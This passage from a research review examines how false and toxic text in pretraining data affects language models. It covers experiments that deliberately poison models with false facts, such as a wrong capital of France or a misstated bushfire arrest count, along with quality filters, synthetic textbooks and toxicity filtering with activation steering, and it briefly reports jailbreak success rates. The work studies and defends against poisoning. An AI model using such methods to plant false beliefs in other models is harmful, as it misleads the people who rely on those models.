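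True documents would multiply too, so the share of false ones on each subject would stay the same. In the coughing example, the classifier would reduce 70 false documents to 7 and 30 true ones to 28 or 29, cutting the myth's share from 70% to about 20%. The same filter would help less with a false claim that no other documents contradict, because even a few hundred surviving documents might be enough to teach it to a model.

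### Larger doses in later training

A finished model usually knows the correct answer already, and researchers who start from one have tended to use larger doses of false text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on many machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. Models typically began to adopt false claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of existing models with different proportions of poisoned text. When 50 to 100% of the text was poisoned, more than 55% of answers switched from correct to false, while overall performance held up.

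Tian and Rizoiu's main experiment also belongs to this group. They trained eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". As a control, they trained the same models on an equal number of true statements. They varied the dose, meaning the number of added statements per country, from 128 to 4,000. In the two models for which they report the share, false text made up about 21% of the training tokens at a dose of 500 and 35% at 1,000. The experiment is of little help in estimating the smallest dose that matters in pretraining, but it is more useful for studying what happens once a model has absorbed a false claim.

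At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8 to 100% of direct comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the models would use the false capital in a game that had not appeared in training.

1. A board shows eight cards, each naming a city. One is the country's true capital and one is the false capital from training.
2. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions without seeing the board. Each question names four of the cities and asks whether the capital is among them.
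3. A fixed rule picks the card that best fits the seven answers. The rule can correct one wrong answer, and the false card usually needs at least three wrong answers to beat the true one.

The table gives results for four of the eight models at a dose of 1,000. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the control and the second for the model trained on false statements.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct comparisons | False card chosen in the game | True card chosen in the game |
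|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Across all eight models, false training made the models choose the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. The direct comparisons showed a larger change, partly because the rule tolerates errors, but a gap appeared even on single questions. When a question separated the two capitals, the smallest model favored the false side on 42.4% of boards after false training, compared with 27 to 29% after true training. The direct comparisons may also exaggerate the change, because a model can rank Berlin above Paris without being likely to write either.

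Asking a model directly could also miss damage. At a dose of 500, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 12 of the 18 boards on which false training changed its choice from the true card to the false one. Much of the lost accuracy in the game came from choices of a third city, so checking only for the planted error would have understated the harm.

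Broad benchmarks also failed to detect the change. Tian and Rizoiu trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on text that put the spleen on the right side of the body, and it gave the false location on all 12 of their targeted tests. It scored only 0.2 points lower on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions, than a model trained on the true location. Only six of those questions mention the spleen, and the model trained on the false location correctly answered the two that ask where it is.

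### The false story and the false number

Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation in a smaller proportion. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 passages based on the posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

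Fifteen of the model's 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text and three of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, and others gave numbers such as 13 or 133.

To find out what taught the model this story, they varied the number and the wording in the passages separately. The model told the false story in 58.3% of answers after training on passages about "arrests for arson" that gave the correct number, 24, but never after training on passages that described charges, even when they gave the wrong number, 183. A filter that searched for the false number would therefore miss text that teaches the false story. Even after training on the corrected posts, the model gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as after training on the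 false posts.

### Correcting a model afterwards

If a filter misses too much false text, a developer could try to repair the model later. In Tian and Rizoiu's tests, further training on text that left out the affected countries did not help. In one test, it raised the number of answers that began with the false city from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on true statements restored the direct answers but not performance in the card game. In one experiment, a model trained first on text in which every true statement of a capital had been replaced with a false one, and then on the true statements. It preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of comparisons but chose the right card in only 10.8% of games, where random picks would give 12.5%. Models that had never trained on the false statements chose the right card in 88.4% of games after the same correction.

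Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions that depend on it. Their figures also suggest that the correction itself caused much of the damage, since before it the poisoned models had chosen the right card in 81.1 to 93.5% of games. After the correction, the models answered "true" to about half of the questions, whether or not that was right. They chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so they had not simply gone back to the old belief.

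This result comes from three runs of one 1.5-billion-parameter model. In some of the other models, the correction also harmed versions that had never trained on false statements, so poisoning could not have been the only cause. Accuracy in the game fell much less, from 88.8% to 82.7%, when the false statements were added alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. That setup is closer to the situation of a developer whose corpus contains both a myth and its denials, but it still tests correction after training, not refutations in the corpus from the start.

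## Do quality filters and textbook-style data make models more factual?

The filtering example above assumed a classifier that recognises false documents, but the filters that developers run over whole corpora mostly select for other qualities, such as resemblance to encyclopedia articles. Models trained on the selected documents do better on exams in science and general knowledge. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether they also repeat fewer misconceptions.

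### How a quality classifier works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the standard method. (The paper's original title was *The Data-Quality Illusion*.)

1. The developer chooses a small set of reference texts. For its first LLaMA model, Meta used Wikipedia.
2. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers that summarises its wording and subject. Nait Saada and colleagues used 384 numbers per document.
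3. A simple classifier learns to tell reference texts from ordinary web pages, using equal numbers of each. For any new page, it gives a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the page came from the reference set.
4. The developer ranks all the pages by score and keeps the top fraction.

The classifier must use little compute because it has to run on the entire corpus. For this reason, *MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on a small open model, uses a very light classifier called fastText, although classifiers built on language models generally perform better.

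FineWeb-Edu, a popular open corpus, came from a variant of this method that uses a language model's ratings instead of reference texts. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the team used Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score the pages in FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion.

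Llama's instructions were to award points for information on educational topics, relevance to the school curriculum, coherence, clear writing and reasoning that is easy to follow, but they had no criterion for accuracy. The small model agreed well with Llama about which pages were educational, with an F1 score of 82%, but this score doesn't measure whether the pages were factually correct.

### What the score measures

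A tidy article titled "How to survive a heart attack when you are alone" might explain what the heart does, claim that hard coughing keeps the blood moving and give numbered instructions. In a forum thread about the same claim, a nurse might reply, between jokes and a broken link, that it is nonsense and you should call an ambulance. Under Llama's instructions, the article could score three or four points and the thread perhaps one. Llama might mark the article down for repeating a myth, but the instructions don't require this.

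In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) measured how much presentation alone affects the score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two Nvidia classifiers rose by larger amounts, to about 1.6. The rewrite lifted roughly 5 to 7% of pages over the usual threshold of 3, depending on the classifier. FineWeb-Edu scores rose in all 26 subject areas they tested.

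Removing clutter may justify some of that rise. But Llama, the language model that supplies the ratings, also seems to score pages too highly. On 100 pages chosen because the rewrite had changed their scores the most, human raters following the same instructions gave scores that were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not sort their pages into true and false, so their study shows that style can get a page past the filter but does not measure how often this happens with pages that contain myths.

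The filter moved the corpus away from forums and towards encyclopedias and academic papers, and the models trained on the filtered text show the same shift. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On a sample of Reddit posts, a model trained on FineWeb had a perplexity of 23.8, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu had 29.9. On Wikipedia's pages about nutrition, the FineWeb model had a perplexity of 10.1, and the FineWeb-Edu model had 8.5. The shift in the corpus also disadvantages some groups of writers.

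This could reduce misconceptions indirectly. Encyclopedias rarely endorse the coughing myth, while forums spread it as well as rebut it. The mathematics of the standard method gives some support to this hope. If the classifier is as good as it can be, Nait Saada and colleagues note, a page's score is

s = p(reference) / [p(reference) + p(web)],

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding such a page among the reference texts and on the web. Suppose that one kind of page makes up 3 in a million reference texts and 1 in a million web pages. Its score is 3/4. Another kind makes up 10 in a million of both, so it scores only 1/2, although it is more typical of the reference texts. The score therefore penalises whatever is common on the web and rare in the reference set, which is a fair description of many myths.

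In practice, the classifier may be too crude to distinguish a false claim from its correction. "Coughing can stop a heart attack" and "coughing cannot stop a heart attack" differ by one word, and the few hundred numbers that summarise a whole page may barely change with it. The choice of reference texts also matters. The filter behind DCLM, another open corpus, used machine-written sample conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, so it might be more likely than FineWeb-Edu's to keep the nurse's reply.

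Li, Cao and colleagues found that models tend to favor claims written in a formal style, so polish also gives a myth an advantage after it passes the filter.

### What filtering improves

The gains on standard tests are substantial. The FineWeb team trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and the other on its educational subset. Training on the subset raised the score on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, from 33% to 37%, where guessing would yield 25%. The score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%.

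Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) made such comparisons more systematic in *DataComp-LM*. In their testbed, DCLM, researchers filter the same pool of web text and train models by the same recipe, so only the data differs. Among models with 7 billion parameters, MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44%, depending on the details of the filter. The best classifier they tried was one of the simplest, based on single words and pairs of adjacent words. Human judgments of quality helped little in choosing training text. A model trained for longer on their final corpus scored 64% on MMLU, about the same as Mistral 7B, a strong open model of that size.

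Resemblance to the reference texts does not explain these gains. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus, using five different reference sets. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on the easier ARC questions. But with four of the five sets, the models became worse at predicting the reference texts themselves once the filter was strict enough, and with two of them they ended up worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. (The exception used the ARC questions as the reference set.)

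The formula accounts for this because a strict filter selects pages unlike the rest of the web, so they match only the part of the reference set that also differs from it. The team divided one reference set into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top-scoring group and sharply worsened prediction of the lowest-scoring one. The top group also happened to be closest to the test questions.

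Nait Saada and colleagues also used a filtered fifth of the web corpus as a new reference set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set scored 50.1%, while a model trained on the 1% of web text ranked most similar to it scored 53.8%. They conclude that quality filtering works more by removing bad text than by finding text like the reference set.

They also asked whether the score really measures quality. They reasoned that if one text is cleaner than another, training on the clean text should help a model even with the dirty text. This mostly held when they scrambled the word order in some documents to make dirty text. It did not hold for the classifier's scores, which they think reflect style and subject more than quality.

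We can't learn much about misconceptions from these gains. MMLU mostly tests whether a model knows a fact, and ARC mostly tests whether it can reason from simple science. The wrong options in these tests may not be answers that anyone believes. Training a model to answer factual questions can even make it less truthful about misconceptions, as happened when Joshi and colleagues trained a model on trivia.

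### Textbooks written by models

Much of the training text for Microsoft's Phi models is synthetic, meaning that other language models wrote it, often in the style of a textbook. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reported that phi-1.5, an early version trained without any web data, matched other models of its size. Adding filtered web text improved its mathematics and coding.

Recall of isolated facts has been a weaker point. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 73.9%, slightly below the 75.2% of Mistral 7B, a model half its size. A smaller Phi-3 model scored 58.1%.

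The next model, phi-4, also had 14 billion parameters, but most of its training data was synthetic text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) compares it with its predecessor and with GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger model of the time. The table gives the results as percentages. SimpleQA is the original version of the short factual questions in SimpleQA Verified.

| Test | Phi-3, 14 billion | Phi-4, 14 billion | GPT-4o |
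|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 44.6 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.2 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 77.9 | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| SimpleQA (facts from memory) | 7.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o in mathematics and science, but its score for recalling facts was less than half its predecessor's. That drop may overstate how much knowledge was lost if phi-4 declined to answer more often. Comparing the models before post-training avoids this problem and shows a smaller contrast. At that stage, phi-4 scored 8 to 9 points higher than its predecessor on MATH and 0.7 to 1.5 points lower on TriviaQA. The extra synthetic text evidently helped reasoning much more than recall, though the two models also differed in other ways.

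A plausible explanation is that textbooks teach methods that apply to many problems but leave out most individual facts, such as birthdays and place names. Even if they included these facts, a small model would have limited room to store them. This matters because many misconceptions concern facts that no school subject covers. For example, a model trained on textbooks may never learn the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, or its correction.

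Abdin and colleagues also give a reason to rewrite forum text instead of dropping it. They argue that if a fact appears only in forums, the model will give it a low probability in a conversation with an assistant, because the two kinds of text look so different. Rewriting the fact in an assistant's style makes it easier for the model to use. By this reasoning, the nurse's reply could have little effect on an assistant even if it passed the filter.

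Synthetic text is only as accurate as the model that writes it. Abdin and colleagues found that small errors in the source pages could seriously degrade the documents made from them, so they selected those pages carefully. Where collected questions lacked reliable answers, they generated several answers with a model and kept the most common one. This works well when the model's wrong answers differ from one another, but if its usual answer is a misconception, voting selects that misconception even more often. If a model gives the coughing myth in 70% of its answers, a majority vote among 11 answers will pick the myth about 92% of the time.

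### Does filtering still pay as compute grows?

Filtering discards most of the web, which matters little when a developer has only enough computing power to train on a fraction of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested what happens when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. The loosest filter only checked for common English words, and the strictest was the full DCLM pipeline. They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped.

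The smallest model always did better with most of the filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair, so the team repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM text. The unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and had enough training.

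Even deliberate junk did little lasting harm. Mohri and colleagues added documents made of random letters and others with shuffled words. Small models got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters improved when the shuffled text was up to several times the size of the original sample. The researchers suggest that shuffled text still carries information. For example, a scrambled sentence about the capital of France keeps "France" and "Paris" together.

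Larger samples needed disproportionately more training before filtering stopped helping. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook a moderately filtered version after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. The team extends this trend to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and estimates that filtering would stop helping at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. They expect filtering to remain important until roughly that point. The estimate is very rough, because the corpus is 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

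For this result, the team measured how well models predict text from web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbooks. Three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science gave similar but noisier results. The team did not test for misconceptions, and they expect false text to affect models differently than junk does. A large model can learn to separate gibberish from ordinary prose, but a fluent page that names the wrong capital of France looks like any other page about France. They write that enough such pages would teach the model the wrong capital.

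They argue that this is rare in Common Crawl. They searched for documents matching questions from four MMLU subjects and asked GPT-5 mini whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, biology and genetics, there were 12 to 16 supporting documents for every contradicting one. In world religions, they found no contradicting documents. This is reassuring about exam questions, but few of those are likely to concern misconceptions.

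An appendix to the same paper shows when a filter makes a model more correct. It assumes that a well-trained model answers according to the documents most similar to the question, much like the counting model used for the coughing myth. Let p be the correct answer's share of those documents before filtering, and let r be the fraction of false documents that the filter keeps divided by the fraction of true documents that it keeps. After filtering, the correct answer's share is p / [p + (1 − p)r], and the model's penalty on that answer falls by −log[p + (1 − p)r]. The filter helps only if r is below 1, meaning that it keeps a larger fraction of the true documents than of the false ones.

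The table applies this to the 70 false and 30 true documents about coughing. The second row uses the same imperfect filter as the earlier example, and the numbers in the last two rows are invented.

| Filter | False documents kept | True documents kept | r | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 1 | 30% |
| Targets the myth | 10 | 20 | 0.21 | 67% |
| Strict, but indifferent to truth | 14 | 6 | 1 | 30% |
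| Favors polish, and the myth is better written | 35 | 6 | 2.5 | 15% |

A filter that removes 80% of the documents leaves the model just as likely to repeat a myth if it removes true and false ones at the same rate. A quality classifier could remove false pages at a higher rate than true ones when a myth circulates mainly in sloppy posts, and at a lower rate when the myth appears in well-edited health advice. A researcher could test this without training a model by collecting pages for and against a few hundred misconceptions and running a public classifier on them.

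### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have filtered a whole pretraining corpus specifically for misinformation and then measured whether the model became more truthful. *A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2025) asserts that purifying the data keeps misinformation out of the model, but the methods it describes for building more truthful datasets are training a model to say "I don't know", labelling answers for safety and looking facts up in an outside source. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models to compare the effects of the age, subject, quality and toxicity of pretraining text, but did not test the effect of its truth. The case for removal therefore rests on indirect evidence from planted falsehoods, invented data and filters built for other purposes.

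The closest attempt is *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026), which scored web pages for how factually accurate they were, how engaging they were and how well they taught. For each quality, GPT-4.1 mini compared pairs of excerpts and chose the better one. It judged accuracy by correctness, precision, consistency and the absence of unsupported claims. A smaller model learned to predict these choices, which it did correctly about 92% of the time on average, and then scored 322 million documents from FineWeb-Edu. The team kept the 16% that were above the median on all three qualities.

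The models had a billion parameters and were trained on 45 billion tokens, 70% of which was web text. When that web text came from the selected pages instead of ordinary FineWeb-Edu, the average score on nine tests rose from 38.1% to 39.0%. Scores improved most on science questions and a test of common sense, and barely changed on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge.

The team also accidentally trained a model on pages chosen with a stricter threshold for the teaching score and looser thresholds for accuracy and engagement. That model scored slightly higher, at 39.6%, so the results don't show that the accuracy score caused the gains. But each result comes from a single training run, and the starting corpus had already been through one quality filter. None of the nine tests targets misconceptions.

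The accuracy score also needs checking. It comes from a language model that may have learned some of the same misconceptions, and it can be low for text that misleads nobody. Scores for preschool materials split into a high group and a low group, and Garrod and colleagues suspect that the low group consists of fairy tales.

A direct test would be feasible at this scale. Each of their training runs took about 48 hours on eight graphics processors, and scoring the whole corpus took about 2,300 processor-hours. A researcher could train one model on the full corpus, a second without the pages that score lowest for accuracy, and a third without an equal number of pages that match those in subject and style. The third model is needed to tell whether a gain comes from removing inaccurate pages or from removing bad writing or a whole topic. The test would have to score answers for informativeness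 as well as truth.

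## What did removing toxic text do to detection and control?

Researchers have not tested what filtering falsehoods out of pretraining data does to a model, but they have tested filtering out toxic text, meaning text that is insulting, profane, threatening or sexually explicit. Models trained on the filtered corpus wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. A later experiment suggested that some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to control in post-training. If the same held for falsehood, developers would have a reason to keep misconceptions in the corpus. But the benefit was large on some tests and absent on others, and recognising a false claim takes different knowledge from recognising an insult.

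### Filtering for toxicity and for quality

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested toxicity and quality filters in a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The toxicity filter used Perspective API, an automated tool trained on online forum comments, to score how likely each document was to be toxic, from 0 to 1. The team removed documents that scored above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.95 to 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents instead. The quality filter was a classifier Google had used for its PaLM model, which favors pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. For the toxicity and quality filters, a lower threshold removes more documents.

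The team tested each model in three ways:

- **Toxic output:** The model continued each prompt 25 times, and the team measured how often at least one continuation had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. They also used prompts about gender, race and religion.
- **Detection:** They finetuned the model on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text and tested whether it could pick out new ones.
- **Question answering:** They finetuned the model to answer questions and tested it on sets drawn from Wikipedia, the web, books, science and other sources.

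The table gives the results for C4, a corpus of web pages from 2019. The last three columns show average percentage changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Filter and threshold | Text left | Toxic output | Detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, inverse | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Toxicity, 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
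| Toxicity, 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity, 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Quality, inverse | 73% | +9.7% | −0.9% | −3.1% |
| Quality, 0.975 | 91% | +7.3% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| Quality, 0.95 | 84% | +10.4% | +1.1% | +1.0% |
| Quality, 0.9 | 73% | +11.1% | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| Quality, 0.7 | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |

The strictest toxicity filter, with a threshold of 0.3, halved toxic output but made the model worse at detection and question answering. Milder filters did less harm. At a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third and detection by less than 2%. Most of the extra loss at 0.3 came from DynaHate, a set of hateful text designed to be hard to classify. On its last round, the detection score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On a set of posts with offensive implications,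 it fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. The filtered model could still recognise most offensive text but had more trouble with difficult cases.

The inverse filter had the opposite effect on all three measures, and the model trained on its data detected toxicity better than any other in the toxicity experiment. The trade-off also appeared in The Pile, but the strictest filter cut toxic output by only 31% there. A cruder filter removed every C4 document that contained a word from a list of obscenities. It discarded more text than the classifier did at a threshold of 0.7 but had about the same effect on toxic output and detection.

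Quality filtering improved question answering and, at most thresholds, detection, but it also raised toxic output. One reason may be that the classifier favors text like that in books, which are well edited but contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources in The Pile. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality pages also raised toxic output. A filter built for one purpose can make something else worse, so a quality filter may not remove misconceptions as a side effect.

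Longpre and colleagues advise developers to give detection priority over reducing toxic output during pretraining, since other methods can reduce toxic output later.

### Was it the toxicity or the lost text?

The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the corpus, so the model may have done worse because its training text was less varied. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for question answering. They trained every model for the same number of steps, so a model with a smaller corpus went through the same documents more often.

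Losing text doesn't always lower scores. The strictest version of the quality filter removed more than half of the corpus, and both detection and question answering improved. But it removed different documents than the toxicity filter did, so it isn't a proper control. A better test would remove the same amount of non-toxic text.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a test on a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced the model's social bias significantly and its general performance slightly. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences lowered performance by the same amount but did not reduce bias as much. This suggests that the performance loss came from having less text, while the fall in bias came from removing toxicity. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) is consistent with this. It reports that rewriting toxic text, which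 keeps most of the information, made models much less toxic with a negligible effect on other tasks.

Longpre and colleagues have no such control for detection, and they trained each model only once, so some of their differences are small enough to be noise. Their two sets of results also give different scores for the model trained on all of C4, such as 91.2 and 93.1 on the collection of posts with offensive implications. The model trained with the inverse toxicity filter scored 93.2 there, which is 2.0 points above the first score but only 0.1 above the second. The model trained with the strictest quality filter came within a point of the inverse-filter model on all four detection tests, so extra toxic text is not the only way to improve detection.

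The fall in toxic output is too large to dismiss in this way, but it was measured with Perspective, which was also used to choose the documents to remove. A filtered model might therefore avoid what Perspective flags while still producing text that people would find offensive.

### Why exposure might make a model easier to control

Most users only encounter a model after post-training, so its toxicity at that stage matters most to them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes post-training work better. They start from earlier evidence that post-training bypasses a model's ability to produce toxic text rather than erasing it. They argue that if the ability remains anyway, it may be better for the model to have a clear internal representation of toxicity that post-training can suppress.

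Their explanation depends on how models represent concepts. Suppose that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal activations. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j,

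where each v is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. Entanglement is therefore the largest absolute cosine between that direction and any other. It is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them.

For example, three concepts spread evenly in a two-dimensional space each have an entanglement of 0.5. Now say toxicity and medicine are only 20 degrees apart, and the third concept is at right angles to the line midway between them. Toxicity and medicine then each have an entanglement of 0.94, and the third concept has 0.17. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.94 units away from medicine, so trying to make the model polite could damage its medical knowledge.

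Li and colleagues first studied entanglement in a toy model with four dimensions. Its training text came from three rules, each of which cycles through the same four symbols in a different order. A cycle can start at any symbol, so there are 12 patterns. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be below 0.43. The team made one rule rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When the rule was rare, its patterns were more entangled than the rest. As the team added examples of the rule, the entanglement of its patterns fell towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8. By analogy, a model that has read little toxic text might represent toxicity in a way that overlaps heavily with unrelated concepts.

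They then trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained two models with different random seeds at each step. They kept the amount of clean C4 text the same, so the total training text grew with the share of 4chan text, from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens.

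To see how well the models represented toxicity, the team trained linear probes on each model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They tested whether the probes could identify toxic statements in ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hateful text about minority groups. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. The 25% model also had more heads with especially high probe accuracy, which matters because the team's steering method uses only the best heads.

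But they measured entanglement only in the toy model. Probe accuracy shows how well a direction separates toxic text from other text, not whether it overlaps with the directions for other concepts. So the probe results support the idea that toxic text improves the representation of toxicity, but they don't confirm that lower entanglement is the reason.

### How much control 10% toxic text bought

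Li and colleagues steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the models wrote. The table shows results for 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. Toxicity is Perspective's score from 0 to 100. Language loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

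| 4chan text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Language loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| None | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| None | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| None | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

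Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. When both were strongly steered, it was much less toxic, but the steering also damaged it more, raising its language loss to 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model. It's fairer to compare models with similar losses. The 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) was much less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model with strong steering (2.88), scoring 8.19 against 19.82, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 14.28 against 13.33. With weak steering, where the losses were also similar, the 4chan model was less toxic on both benchmarks.

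The advantage is large on ToxiGen but modest at best on RealToxicityPrompts. One possible reason is that the probes were trained on ToxiGen. If the team steered with directions from those probes, the method should work best there. The 4chan posts also came from a political board where hostility towards minorities is common, so they are closer to ToxiGen than to general rudeness.

Li and colleagues chose the 10% mixture because steering had worked best on it in the ToxiGen test, so the comparison slightly favors that mixture. Above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again but stayed less toxic than the clean model.

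Results for two standard post-training methods also differ. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The table shows how toxicity after each method changed when the share of 4chan posts in the pretraining text went from 0% to 10%.

| Post-training | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Language loss |
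|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 39.27 → 37.62 | 28.00 → 25.78 | 2.68 → 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 → 27.45 | 29.67 → 13.02 | 2.71 → 2.73 |

With supervised finetuning, the 4chan text lowered toxicity by only about two points. But the 4chan model had been 8 to 15 points more toxic before finetuning, so finetuning removed that gap. With DPO, the 4chan text lowered toxicity by 11 points on one test and almost 17 on the other. This is the best evidence for the paper's claim, because toxicity fell on both tests while language loss stayed nearly the same. The paper doesn't explain why the benefit was so much larger with DPO than with supervised finetuning.

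The evidence on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, is weaker. The team used an automated attack on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, it succeeded on 92 requests (46%) against the clean model and 77 (38.5%) against the 4chan model. If the models were equally vulnerable and the two sets of results were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time, well above the usual 5% threshold. The steering had also degraded the 4chan model more, so part of the gap could reflect a general loss of ability.

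Li and colleagues tested one small model and one source of toxic text, which is too little to support their claim of a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic text. They also added 4chan posts to C4, which is different from restoring what a filter would remove. Longpre and colleagues found that books were the most toxic source in The Pile, and a novel with swearing and sex scenes may teach a model something different from a thread of racist abuse.

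### Evidence from other training runs

No published study seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiment with larger models. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a somewhat larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and filtered 600 billion tokens for harmful content. The success rate of attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. But the researchers also rewrote harmful pages, added examples of refusals and tagged unsafe text, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

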